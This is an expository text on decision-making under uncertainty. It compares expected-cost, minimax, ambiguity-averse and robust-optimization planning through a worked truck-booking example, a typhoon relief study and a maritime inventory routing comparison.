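No probabilities fit both answers. The first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, because yellow wins under either option. Together, the answers violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on events in which both pay the same.

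Minimax doesn't explain the answers either, because every bet pays nothing at worst. Ellsberg's explanation is that people also care about ambiguity, which is how scarce or unreliable their information about the probabilities is. They know that the chance of red is one in three, but the chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three. Ellsberg reported that a number of people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms.

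Ellsberg proposed a rule for such cases. In terms of cost, the planner scores each plan as

ρ × (average cost under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (highest average cost under any reasonable estimate),

where ρ (rho) is the planner's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the haulier's best estimate of *p* is 0.1%, but anything up to 1% seems reasonable. No margin then scores 10ρ + 100(1 − ρ), and full cover scores about 60. The haulier should choose full cover if ρ is below 0.44 and no margin if it is higher.

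A follower of Savage would complain that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person answering that the estimate is good enough for betting pennies but not for large stakes. When the stakes are large, this person prefers a plan whose average cost changes little if the estimate is wrong, as long as it doesn't cost much more under the best estimate. For the haulier, full cover costs 50 more per voyage under the best estimate and 40 less if *p* is 1%, so the case for it is reasonable but not decisive. The rule also tends to favour familiar options, and Ellsberg notes that it may lead people to keep a practice with known but high risks instead of trying one whose risks are unclear.

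### Planning for the worst reasonable distribution

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives axioms for the most cautious version of this idea. Like a distributionally robust planner, the decision-maker judges each choice by the worst distribution in a set, but uses expected utility instead of average cost.

Gilboa and Schmeidler depart from Savage's approach mainly in how they treat hedging. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and you don't mind which colour you bet on. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A person who dislikes ambiguity may prefer that to betting on either colour directly. The usual independence axiom rules out this preference, so they replaced it with a weaker one, which says only that mixing each of two options with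 the same certain outcome should not reverse the choice between them. They also assumed that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. They then proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these and a few standard axioms chooses as if applying the worst-distribution rule to some set of distributions.

If the haulier's range for *p* is 0 to 0.5%, leaving no margin costs at most 50 on average and full cover at most 60, so the haulier leaves no margin. If the range extends to 1%, leaving no margin could cost 100 on average, so the haulier chooses full cover. The choice depends on the top of the range, which the theorem doesn't help the haulier set. Ellsberg had already objected that a planner who looks only at the worst distribution ignores evidence about which distributions are more plausible.

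A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, gives the rule a smaller role. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set. If the haulier is sure that *p* is between 1% and 5%, full cover passes this test. If the range is 0 to 1%, neither plan passes, but the haulier still has to book the truck. One way to decide is to judge each plan by its worst distribution, and the paper calls the resulting choice subjectively rational.

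### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

Harsanyi gives the best-known argument against maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose you live in New York and can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly, and the plane might crash. A maximin planner has to stay in New York, no matter how safe the flight is or how good the job is. The same planner could never cross a street or drive over a bridge, because either could end in a fatal accident.

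Harsanyi objects that maximin lets an extremely improbable event determine the choice. With the lump sum, a minimax haulier chooses full cover even if the chance of a late ship is one in a million. The haulier then pays 60 on nearly every voyage to avoid an average loss of 0.01. If the chance were exactly zero, the haulier would drop the margin, so a change in probability too small to measure changes the plan completely. The expected-cost plan also changes abruptly, when the chance reaches 0.6%, but at that point the two margins cost the same on average.

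This is a strong argument against pure minimax, but it applies much less to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A haulier who is confident that *p* is below one in a million can apply the rule with that limit and choose no margin. Airline passengers likewise know that crashes are very rare, even if they don't know the exact rate. Expected utility has the same problem when a planner treats some outcome as infinitely bad, because any positive probability of that outcome then outweighs everything else.

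Harsanyi also claims that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it does about as well as maximising expected utility. The lump-sum example fits this claim at *p* = 5%, where both rules lead to full cover. But the claim is harder to apply if the planner doesn't know whether *p* is 0.1% or 1%, because the expected-cost plan differs between the two.

Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in a theory of justice. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". This distinction may protect the theory of justice from Harsanyi's criticism, but it doesn't help a planner who wants to use maximin for arrival times.

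### A limited defence of maximin

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends maximin for some catastrophic risks under three conditions taken from Rawls: the planner can't assign probabilities, cares little about what the riskier option might gain, and would find its worst outcome unacceptable. In an example Sunstein borrows from Stephen Gardiner, one option either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second is plainly better. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which excludes dangers that are merely imaginable.

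Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes people can assign probabilities, which the first condition rules out. However, Sunstein accepts that the objection may hold if the planner can put narrow bounds on a small probability, and that complete ignorance of probabilities is "pretty rare". A haulier with 500 punctual arrivals on record isn't completely ignorant of the probabilities, though one using a port that opened last week may be close to it.

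The conditions make the defence easier to sustain, but it then applies to fewer cases. If protection costs almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to justify it. Sunstein takes this objection seriously and instead asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the planner gives up to avoid it. Suppose one option's results range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a lot. For the truck, the haulier gives up 60 to avoid a loss of 10,000, so full cover is the better choice by Sunstein's criteria if *p* is truly unknown.

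The answer may change if there are many such dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on eliminating 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes that it can't afford to deal with other serious harms, including some with a 90% chance of happening. Likewise, protecting against 167 unrelated threats at 60 each would cost the haulier more than losing the contract. Sunstein's earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. The two positions are compatible, because maximin works best as an occasional rule for a few severe threats that are cheap to avoid.

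### When the average is infinite

So far, every plan has had an average cost, even if the haulier couldn't estimate it. With some distributions of delay, the average doesn't exist. In one example, the charge is again 4 per minute and 95% of ships are on time, but a late ship can be late by any amount over an hour. The chance of a delay longer than *t* minutes is 3/*t*, for *t* of 60 or more. One ship in 20 is more than an hour late, one in 40 more than two hours, and one in 80 more than four.

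The average delay is the area under the curve of P(*d* > *t*), the chance that the ship is still missing after *t* minutes. The stretch from *t* to 2*t* contributes

∫ 3/*s* d*s* from *t* to 2*t* = 3 × ln 2,

or about 2.1 minutes, wherever it starts. The period from one to two hours adds 2.1 minutes to the average, the period from two to four hours adds another 2.1, and so on forever. The total is infinite, and so is the average cost of every margin. If the chance fell like 1/*t*², each stretch would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. The average is infinite whenever the chance falls like 1/*t* or more slowly.

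The St Petersburg paradox, which Samuelson discusses, has the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 50 cents to the average prize, so the average is infinite. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that each extra dollar matters less to a player who already has many. This doesn't help the haulier, because a very large bill usually does more harm per dollar than a small one.

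When costs rise steadily by the minute, the haulier can still choose a margin. Two margins that differ by one minute never differ in cost by more than 5, so the average difference between them exists even though neither margin has an average cost. The 80th percentile of the delay is still zero, so a margin of zero is still best. But the haulier can't calculate the average cost of a voyage, so it can't set a price that covers it.

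The haulier may not see the problem in past records, because any finite list of delays has an average. In 1,000 voyages, the longest delay will probably exceed 3,000 minutes, which alone adds more than 3 minutes to the average. In a million voyages, the longest delay will probably exceed 3 million minutes and again add more than 3 minutes. The average therefore never converges, however many records the haulier collects.

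### Limits on losses and on ruin

One solution is to limit the loss. If the haulier's contract caps the late charge at 10,000, the average cost with no margin is about 57. With a cap of 1,000,000, the average is about 112. Bankruptcy can also cap the loss, since a company can't pay more than it has, but its customers or creditors then bear the rest.

The lump sum also caps the loss, so every margin has a finite average cost even with these delays. For margins above an hour, the average is roughly *m* + 30,000/*m*, because the chance of losing the 10,000 is 3/*m*. A margin of about 175 minutes has the lowest average cost, about 340, compared with 500 for no margin. It leaves a 1.7% chance of losing the contract. No full-cover plan exists, because the delays have no upper limit.

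Planners can also make the calculation possible by truncating the distribution, ignoring delays beyond some cutoff, but the answer depends heavily on the cutoff. With the per-minute charge and no margin, the average cost is 38 if the haulier counts delays of up to a day, 61 for up to a week and 109 for up to a year. The haulier is again deciding which delays to consider, much as a worst-case planner does when choosing an uncertainty set.

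A third approach is to limit the probability of ruin and minimise ordinary costs within that limit. Sunstein reports experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which people chose how to share out goods. Most wanted the highest average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum, and Sunstein suggests treating precautions against risk similarly. The limit has to be above zero. Samuelson points out that even a casino with the odds in its favour can reduce, but not eliminate, the chance of a ruinous run of luck. CVaR can't replace the limit here, because the average of the worst outcomes is infinite too.

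Suppose the haulier has 10,000 in cash and pays 4 for each late minute, without a cap. A ship that arrives more than 2,500 minutes after the margin ends would then bankrupt the haulier. The chance of this is 3/(2,500 + *m*), or 0.120% with no margin and 0.117% with an hour's margin. Halving the risk would take a margin of almost 42 hours, which would cost 2,500 on every punctual voyage. Insurance or a contract with a cap would protect the business much better.

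## Plans that can change when news arrives

In most of the examples so far, the haulier books the truck without any news from the ship. The benefit of such news would depend on what the haulier can still change when the news arrives.

### What news is worth

In the original truck example, where 5% of ships are late and each late minute costs 4, a haulier who learns the delay before booking can set the margin equal to it and pay nothing. Without the news, the expected-cost plan costs 12 on average, so an expected-cost planner should value perfect news at 12 per voyage. A minimax planner would pay up to 48, because the news reduces the largest cost from 48 to zero. Paying 48 on every voyage would cost four times the average cost of having no news and no margin.

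The value of 12 depends on the probability *p* of a late ship. For an expected-cost planner, perfect news is worth the lower of 240*p* and 60(1 − *p*). That is 2.4 when *p* is 1% and 6 when *p* is 90%. The value peaks at 48 when *p* is 20%, where the two planners would pay the same price for news.

Real news can be wrong. Suppose a port agent reports whether the ship is late and is right 90% of the time, both for late ships and for ships that are on time. The agent reports a late ship on 14% of voyages, and the ship really is late on 32% of those, which is above the 20% threshold, so the haulier chooses full cover. After a report that the ship is on time, the chance of a late ship is only 0.6%, so the haulier allows no margin. False alarms cost 60 on 9.5% of voyages and missed delays cost 240 on 0.5%, for an average of 6.9. This makes the agent's report worth 5.1. If the agent were right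 less than about 83% of the time, the chance of a late ship would be below 20% even after a report that it was late, so the haulier would ignore the reports and they would be worth nothing.

Even the 90% report has no value to a minimax planner, because both delays remain possible whatever the agent reports. News helps this planner only if it rules out some delays. If the ship could be up to an hour late and the crew guaranteed its arrival within a 30-minute period, the largest cost would fall from 48 to 24.

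Suppose the haulier can also learn the exact delay after booking, and can then move the booking for a fee of 20. With no margin, a late ship costs 20 instead of 240, and the average cost is 1. No booking has a worst-case cost below 20, so a minimax planner can also choose no margin. With a fee of 100, having no margin costs 5 on average, but the minimax planner returns to a margin of 48 minutes and never pays the fee. The two planners can agree on the booking only if the fee is 48 or less.

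### Deciding now and deciding later

*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) calls the decisions a planner must make before the news "here and now" decisions and those that can follow it "wait and see" decisions. A two-stage stochastic programme chooses the first kind to minimise

cost now + E[lowest cost later, given the news].

An adjustable worst-case plan replaces the average with the maximum:

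cost now + largest value of (lowest cost later, given the news).

A fixed worst-case plan makes every decision now, so the same decisions have to work in every scenario.

Suppose two ships pass through the same canal lock on their way to different ports. A fault at the lock will delay them by 60 minutes in total, but nobody knows how the delay will be split. One haulier serves both ports and must pay for standby at each for at least as long as the ship there is late. If the haulier has to arrange standby before the split is known, it needs 60 minutes at each port, or 120 in total, because either ship might take the whole delay. If it can wait until the split is known, 60 minutes in total is enough.

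In a larger problem, the later decisions could depend on the news in any way, which makes the best plan hard to compute. A common simplification is an affine rule, where each later decision is a constant plus a multiple of each number in the news. For the two ships, the rule could set the first port's standby equal to the first ship's delay and the second port's to 60 minus that delay, so the total is always 60. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that affine rules turn the two-stage problem into a single-stage one. Planners can often solve the single-stage problem efficiently, but generally not if the news also changes how much each later decision achieves. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* reports that affine rules are the best possible, or close to it, in many practical cases, including stock control. *An Adaptive Three-Stage Algorithm For Solving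 Adjustable Min-Max-Regret Problems* (2024) applies them to problems where the planner minimises regret.

The planner can instead prepare a few complete plans and choose one when the news arrives. With two plans, the haulier could hold 30 minutes of standby at the first port and 60 at the second if the first ship is at most 30 minutes late, or 60 at the first and 30 at the second if it is later. Both plans total 90 minutes of standby, and preparing more plans brings that total closer to 60.

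| How the haulier sets the standby | Largest total |
|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 120 minutes |
| Two prepared plans | 90 minutes |
| Three prepared plans | 80 minutes |
| Six prepared plans | 70 minutes |
| Affine rule | 60 minutes |

Researchers call this method finite adaptability. *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization* (2023) credits it to Bertsimas and Caramanis, who proved that finding the best set of plans is NP-hard even when the set contains only two. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) shows that, for some classes of problem, the difficulty of choosing a fixed number of plans is between that of choosing a single fixed plan and that of choosing a fully adjustable one.

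### Waiting for a better storm forecast

Waiting for news can use up the time needed to act on it. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, studied this problem using Typhoon Noru, which struck the Philippines on 25 September 2022. They asked when a relief organisation should have sent drinking water from the United States, given that delivery to storage sites near the coast would take 24 hours.

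Between 49 hours and 1 hour before landfall, the forecast cone, which shows where the storm might go, narrowed from about 220 miles to 110. The expected landfall location also moved about 70 miles south. Water sent early was therefore more likely to end up in the wrong place or in the storm's path, and water sent within the last 24 hours would arrive after the storm.

Kilb and colleagues calculated the results of each dispatch time in three steps.

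1. They chose storage sites to serve 32 cities and towns, using the most likely track in the first forecast and a penalty for sites that the storm might destroy.
2. They kept the stocks at those sites and moved the landfall to each of five stretches of coast. They treated stock in the storm's path as lost and sent the rest to the places that now needed it.
3. They averaged the results using probabilities from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

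The score adds the expected hours needed to complete deliveries, the hours by which the water misses landfall and the expected percentage of unmet demand. Lower scores are better. Two of the totals are one higher than the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Dispatch before landfall | Hours to complete deliveries | Hours late | Unmet demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 hours | 106 | 0 | 29% | 135 |
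| 37 hours | 98 | 0 | 28% | 127 |
| 25 hours | 75 | 0 | 20% | 96 |
| 13 hours | 71 | 11 | 15% | 97 |
| 1 hour | 66 | 23 | 9% | 98 |

Dispatching the water 25 hours ahead has the lowest score, but the last three scores are almost equal. The results are good evidence against sending it 37 or 49 hours ahead, but weak evidence for choosing 25 hours over 1 hour.

The order of the last three also depends on how the score combines hours and percentages. With equal weights, one percentage point of unmet demand counts as much as one hour. If a point counted as much as 1.3 hours, sending the water 1 hour ahead would be the best choice, even though it would arrive 23 hours after landfall. Kilb and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't settle this question. If there are only a few options, they recommend showing decision-makers the time and unmet demand for each.

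A shorter journey makes waiting more attractive. Kilb and colleagues also considered shelter supplies from Australia, which would take 12 hours to arrive. Sending them 13 hours ahead gave a lower time penalty and less unmet demand than sending them earlier.

In Kilb and colleagues' method, the planner makes every decision at the start, so they note that it isn't a two-stage stochastic programme in the usual sense. A planner who checked each new forecast could send the water early if the cone narrowed quickly and hold it back otherwise. That flexibility would matter most where forecasts improve late. Kilb and colleagues cite research showing that errors in 48-hour storm-track forecasts can be nearly twice as large in the western Pacific as in the Atlantic.

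### Probabilities for the storm, worst cases for the roads

Once the supplies were at the storage sites, trucks had to deliver them over roads that the storm might have blocked. Kilb and colleagues switched to a worst-case method for this stage because nobody publishes probabilities for the failure of each stretch of road, as forecasters do for a storm's track. Estimating them would require detailed information about rainfall, drainage, debris and the condition of the road. Kilb and colleagues also argue that severe disasters are too rare for good and bad results to average out.

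Their method alternates between a planner, called Blue, and an adversary, called Red.

1. Blue finds the best delivery routes with every road open.
2. Red looks for the roads that carry the most trucks and raises the cost of using them.
3. Blue plans again with the new costs, and the process repeats.

The first plan sent most trucks north from Manila along one main corridor. After three rounds, many had moved to other routes.

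| Truck trips | First plan | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Central corridor | 109 | 38 |
| Eastern corridor | 18 | 61 |
| Western corridor | 1 | 25 |
| Busiest single stretch of road | 31 | 22 |

The new plan delivered supplies more slowly at first, but both plans completed about 90% of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes. Protection added little delay because there were other roads of similar length. Kilb and colleagues point out that it would add much more on a network where the only alternative was a long detour.

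These figures show that the trucks were less concentrated, but not how many deliveries would get through if a road failed. Red also targets busy roads instead of checking every combination of failures, so the final plan isn't necessarily the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

A robot planner described in *StochSIPP* (2026) divides the problem in a similar way. It allows the robot to enter only places that are certain to be safe at that time. Among the plans that satisfy this rule, it uses probabilities to choose the one with the earliest expected arrival, and it updates the route as the robot's sensors detect more.

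### When the landfall time is also uncertain

In the Noru study, the planner counts back from a known landfall time. Siddig and Song (2022), in *Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Methods for Adaptive Disaster Relief Logistics Planning*, also consider hurricanes whose landfall time is random. Their planner buys relief supplies and moves them towards the coast as the storm approaches. The storm's position and strength change randomly from one period to the next, with probabilities the planner knows.

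They compare three ways of minimising expected cost. A fixed plan sets every purchase and shipment at the start. A replanning method makes a new plan in each period but carries out only that period's part. A fully adaptive plan specifies in advance what to do for every position and strength the storm might have. Because all three have the same objective, the comparison shows how much the ability to respond to news matters.

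The table shows how much each method's average cost exceeded the cost with perfect foresight when the landfall time was random. The first row omits one of nine test cases because that case's printed figures for two methods are copies of another case's.

| Rise in costs as the storm approaches | Fully adaptive | Replanning | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0% | 0% | about 2,980% |
| Moderate | 76% | 587% | 1,902% |
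| Steep | 225% | 324% | 941% |

If costs hardly rise, the planner can wait until the storm is close and then buy what is needed. A fixed plan can't do this, so it costs about 30 times as much as perfect foresight. If costs rise steeply, the planner does better to buy nearly everything at the start. That leaves less to adjust later, so the three methods differ less in cost.

Flexibility is less valuable when the landfall time is known. In that case, the fixed plan's average cost was between 362% and 723% above the cost with perfect foresight, depending on how fast costs rose. When the landfall time is random, the planner doesn't know how many periods remain, like the skier in the rental problem who doesn't know how many days are left in the season. A fixed plan can then schedule shipments for after the storm, but Siddig and Song refunded the cost of those shipments, so the plan's poor results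 come from other mistakes.

The fully adaptive plan takes much more computing. When the landfall time was random and costs rose moderately or steeply, the calculation reached its three-hour limit in every test, while the fixed plan took less than two minutes. Replanning is a compromise that takes less computing than the adaptive plan, but its results were much worse when costs rose moderately. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) also found that replanning lowered costs compared with a fixed plan, in tests of relief deliveries on a network based on New Orleans.

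### Setting off before knowing the destination

Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky (2021), in *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty*, study a vehicle that has several possible targets and learns the true one only after setting off. Until then, it heads for a waypoint from which it can continue to whichever target is the true one.

As a simple example, suppose a truck is halfway between two ports that are 100 km apart. The ship will dock at port A with probability 80% and at port B with probability 20%. If the truck waits *x* km from port A, the average distance left to drive is

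0.8*x* + 0.2 × (100 − *x*) = 20 + 0.6*x*.

An expected-cost planner sends the truck to port A, which leaves a final drive of 20 km on average but 100 km if the ship docks at port B. A worst-case planner keeps it at the midpoint, 50 km from both ports. A planner who wants the lowest average but no final drive over 70 km sends it to a point 30 km from port A, where the final drive averages 38 km.

Qi and colleagues' main example has four possible targets, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%, on a map with a wall and varying travel speeds. There is a fairly good place to wait near the start and a better one further away, so the average-case route depends on when the news is likely to come. In their first version, the news comes either early, at time 0.08, or late, at time 0.4. If there is a 90% chance of early news, the vehicle goes close to the waypoint that would be best if early news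 were certain. If the chance is only 10%, it starts towards the waypoint that is best for late news, even though it will be badly placed if the news comes early.

They also let the news come at any moment, with the same chance at each. With an average wait of 0.4 or 0.05, the vehicle heads for the better, more distant place. With an average wait of 0.033, it goes to the nearby one, because the news would probably come before it could finish the longer trip.

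The worst-case route leads to the place where the drive to the farthest target is shortest. It ignores the targets' probabilities, so it may include a detour toward a very unlikely target. When the time of the news is random, Qi and colleagues still use probabilities for the time and apply the worst case only to the target. If an opponent could also choose the time, the news would come before the vehicle had moved, and the choice of waypoint would not affect the worst case.

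They also calculated the lowest average drive for each limit on the longest one. Distributionally robust plans, which allow for errors in the targets' probabilities, came closer to these results than plans that gave long drives exponentially greater weight, but neither matched them. In another test, they capped the chance of a long final drive at 25%. The best plan was to choose at random between two waypoints, with probabilities of 39% and 61%.

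Someone searching for a hidden object faces a similar choice. *Anytime Metaheuristic Framework for Global Route Optimization in Expected-Time Mobile Search* (2025) explains that a worst-case searcher takes the quickest route that covers the whole area, regardless of where the object is likely to be. An expected-time searcher visits the likely places first and accepts that a complete search may take longer.

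### How much worse a fixed plan can be

Adapting to news can require extra computing and flexible contracts, so planners may want to know how much they would lose by fixing everything in advance. In *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization* (2010), Bertsimas and Goyal studied problems in which the planner has to cover uncertain needs. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best fixed worst-case plan costs at most twice the expected cost of the best plan that adapts.

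The theorem applies when the uncertainty is in the "right-hand sides", the amounts that the plan must cover, and these are never negative. The uncertainty set must be symmetric, meaning that every scenario has a mirror image across the centre. The average scenario must be at the centre or above it, which is true when the probabilities are also symmetric.

Suppose a haulier pays 1 for every minute of standby booked, whether or not the ship is late. The standby has to last until the ship arrives, and every delay from 0 to 60 minutes is equally likely. A fixed plan needs 60 minutes of standby and costs 60. A haulier who can book after learning the delay pays 30 on average, so the fixed plan costs twice as much.

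The proof has four steps.

1. Take the best adaptive plan and look at what it does in the central scenario, which here is a delay of 30 minutes.
2. Double both the decisions made now and the later ones for that scenario. The doubled plan covers a 60-minute delay. In a symmetric set with no negative values, no delay is more than twice the central one, so this single plan covers every scenario.
3. Average the adaptive plan's later decisions over all scenarios. Because the constraints are linear, the averaged decisions cover the average delay, which is at least the central one. They would therefore also work in the central scenario, so the best decisions for that scenario can't cost more. The cost in the central scenario is thus no higher than the plan's average cost.
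4. The doubled plan costs twice as much as the central scenario, and so at most twice the adaptive plan's average cost.

The limit is lower if the need can never be close to zero. Suppose a sailing takes between 10 and 14 hours and the planner has to pay for the whole time. The central need is 12 hours, and multiplying it by 14/12 covers the longest sailing, so the fixed plan costs at most 17% more.

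The limit rises if the average delay is below the centre of its range. Suppose 5% of ships are an hour late and the rest are on time. The average delay is then 3 minutes, a tenth of the central 30, and the limit rises from 2 to 20 under Bertsimas and Goyal's more general theorem. The standby example reaches this limit, since a fixed plan costs 60 and booking after the news costs 3 on average.

The theorem does not cover the original truck example, because the haulier there pays only for the part of the margin that exceeds the delay. If the haulier can book after the news arrives, the cost is zero. Every fixed plan costs more than zero, so none can stay within twice that cost.

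With a lopsided uncertainty set, there may be no useful limit. Suppose nine ships can be late by at most 60 minutes in total, and all combinations of delays within that limit are equally likely. The haulier needs standby for only one of the ships. That ship's average delay is 6 minutes, but a fixed plan has to allow for 60, so it costs ten times as much as booking after the news does on average. With more ships, the ratio is larger. Bertsimas and Goyal point out that flexibility isn't the only reason for the gap in this example. An adjustable worst-case plan also costs 60, because the whole delay might fall on that one ship. A budget of uncertainty that allows one full delay among nine legs gives a set of the same shape, so the theorem's limit of 2 doesn't automatically apply there.

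The limit also fails if prices are uncertain. Suppose nine hauliers each quote a price, and every price from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A customer who sees the quotes before choosing pays 10 on average, while one who must choose beforehand could pay 100.

Doubling a plan isn't always possible. A yes-or-no decision can't be doubled, and twice as many trucks may not fit at the port. The theorem also excludes later decisions that must be whole numbers, because the third step averages them, which can produce fractions.

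Bertsimas and Goyal also compare fixed plans with adjustable worst-case plans. With a symmetric set and uncertain needs, the fixed plan's largest cost is again at most twice the adjustable plan's, even if later decisions must be whole numbers. The example of the two ships at the lock reaches this limit, with 120 minutes of standby under the fixed plan and 60 under the adjustable plan. If prices are uncertain too, the fixed plan's largest cost is at most four times the adjustable plan's.

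If every uncertain quantity has its own range and can reach its worst value regardless of the others, a plan that can change when news arrives has the same worst-case cost as a fixed plan. Suppose each of the two ships could be up to an hour late, whatever happened to the other. Both could be an hour late, so a worst-case planner would need 120 minutes of standby with or without news. If every delay in that range were equally likely, an expected-cost planner who could book after the news would pay for only 60 minutes on average.

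## What happens when both kinds of plan are tested

Bertsimas and Goyal's theorem limits how much a fixed plan can lose, but planners also want to know what each kind of plan costs in ordinary use. Researchers can measure this by running several plans for the same problem through the same simulated delays. Kilb and colleagues didn't do this for Typhoon Noru, because they used probabilities for the storm and worst cases for the roads. The fullest comparison of plans under uncertain travel times is for ships that supply ports.

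### Ships supplying ports

*Comparing techniques for modelling uncertainty in a maritime inventory routing problem* (Rodrigues, Agra and colleagues, 2019) compares 13 ways of planning for ships that carry one product from the ports that make it to the ports that use it. Each port produces or consumes at a steady rate and has limited storage. If a ship is late, a consuming port may run out, and a producing port may have nowhere to put its output. The planner fixes the routes, the order of visits and the quantities to load and unload before knowing the travel times. Arrival times and stock levels then depend on the delays.

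The test problems are based on real data from short-distance shipping, with three to six ports, one to five ships and a 30-day planning period. For 18 of the 21 problems, all 13 methods could find their best plan, and Rodrigues and colleagues tested each of those plans on 1,000 sets of simulated travel times. In these simulations, no sailing takes less than 90% of its average time, but there is no upper limit. About 31% of sailings take longer than average, and one in a hundred takes at least 45% longer than average.

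Most of the 13 methods are variations on four.

- The average-time plan has the lowest routing cost that keeps every port's stock within its limits if each sailing takes its average time.
- The buffer plan also uses average times, but the planner pays a penalty whenever a port's stock comes within about 10% of running out or overflowing.
- The stochastic plan minimises the routing cost plus the expected penalty for backlog, which is the amount by which a port runs short or overflows. It uses 25 sampled scenarios and a penalty of either 5 or 25 per unit.
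- The worst-case plan is a full-cover plan with a budget of uncertainty. It allows no backlog if up to one, two or three sailings take their maximum delay.

The travel times have no natural maximum, so Rodrigues and colleagues had to choose one for the worst-case plans. For each problem, they lengthened all the sailings by the same percentage until no plan could keep the ports within their limits, and used the last percentage that worked. This maximum therefore depends on how much delay the network can absorb, not on how long delays tend to be. For most problems, guarding against three delays was enough to guard against any number of them.

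The table gives averages over the 18 problems, with routing cost measured relative to the average-time plan. A stock-out here means any backlog at all.

| Plan | Routing cost | Average backlog | Largest backlog | Chance of a stock-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average times | 1.00 | 2.2 | 43.3 | 20.3% |
| Stochastic, penalty 5 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 29.4 | 28.0% |
| Stochastic, penalty 25 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 25.1 | 17.6% |
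| Worst-case, one delay | 1.07 | 1.0 | 23.4 | 7.4% |
| Worst-case, three delays | 1.13 | 0.8 | 17.7 | 6.1% |
| 10% stock buffer | 1.06 | 0.6 | 24.1 | 5.0% |

With a penalty of 25, the stochastic plan costs no more to run than the average-time plan and has just over a third of the backlog. Its average backlog is the same as that of the three-delay plan, whose routes cost 13% more. But the three-delay plan has about a third as many stock-outs as the stochastic plan, and its largest backlog is smaller.

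The two plans have the same average backlog, but shortages are smaller and more frequent under the stochastic plan. When a stock-out occurs, the average shortage is about 4.5 units under the stochastic plan and 13 under the three-delay plan (average backlog divided by the chance of a stock-out). The stochastic planner counts a cost for each unit of backlog and nothing extra for the stock-out itself, so it accepts frequent small shortages. The worst-case planner rules out every shortage within the delays considered and ignores what happens beyond them.

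Which result is better depends on what a shortage costs. Suppose every stock-out costs the same, whatever its size. Switching from the stochastic plan to the three-delay plan prevents 11.5 stock-outs in every 100 planning periods and adds 13% to the routing cost, so it is worthwhile only if one stock-out costs more than about 1.1 times the routing bill for the whole period. The buffer prevents slightly more stock-outs and adds only 6%, so it is worthwhile if a stock-out costs more than about half the routing bill. If the cost instead depends on the number of units short, the case for the buffer is weaker, because it reduces the average backlog by only about 0.2 units. Each unit would have to cost more than roughly 30% of the routing bill for the buffer to be worthwhile.

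### How the penalty and the buffer affect the result

Lowering the stochastic plan's penalty from 25 to 5 raises its average backlog from 0.8 to 1.9 units, a larger difference than that between the penalty-25 plan and any of the worst-case plans. At a penalty of 5, running short often costs less than sending a ship. The penalty-5 plan's routes cost 6% less than those of the average-time plan, which has to keep every port supplied. Even in the most favourable of the 1,000 scenarios, the penalty-5 plan has an average backlog of 0.8 units, so some of its shortages are deliberate. Rodrigues and colleagues also tried penalties of 1, 10, 15, 20 and 30, and for most problems these gave the same plan as either 5 or 25.

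The 10% buffer had an advantage because Rodrigues and colleagues judged it suitable after trying 12 combinations of buffer size and penalty on the same 18 problems used to score it. The advantage was probably small, because the chance of a stock-out stayed between 4.8% and 6.2% with buffers of 10%, 15% or 20%, whatever the penalty. A 5% buffer with the lowest penalty had a 10.1% chance of a stock-out but added almost nothing to the routing cost.

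Several other methods use CVaR, the average cost over the worst outcomes. Adding CVaR to the stochastic plan with a penalty of 25 cut the chance of a stock-out from 17.6% to 5.8% and raised the routing cost to 1.11. An expected-cost planner who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can get about the same reliability as the three-delay plan at a slightly lower routing cost. Another method uses a CVaR model to choose a separate buffer for each port visit. It had the lowest average backlog (0.5) and the lowest chance of a stock-out (4.4%) of all 13 methods, with a routing cost of 1.07. These are small improvements on the plain 10% buffer, which needs no probabilities once the planner has chosen its size.

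The worst-case plans also deliver more product. With three delays allowed, ships unload 24% more at the consuming ports than under the average-time plan, while the stochastic plan with a penalty of 25 unloads about as much as the average-time plan. Consumption is fixed, so the extra product ends up in storage as a reserve. The model includes no holding cost, so the worst-case plans look cheaper than they would be for a company that has to finance its stock.

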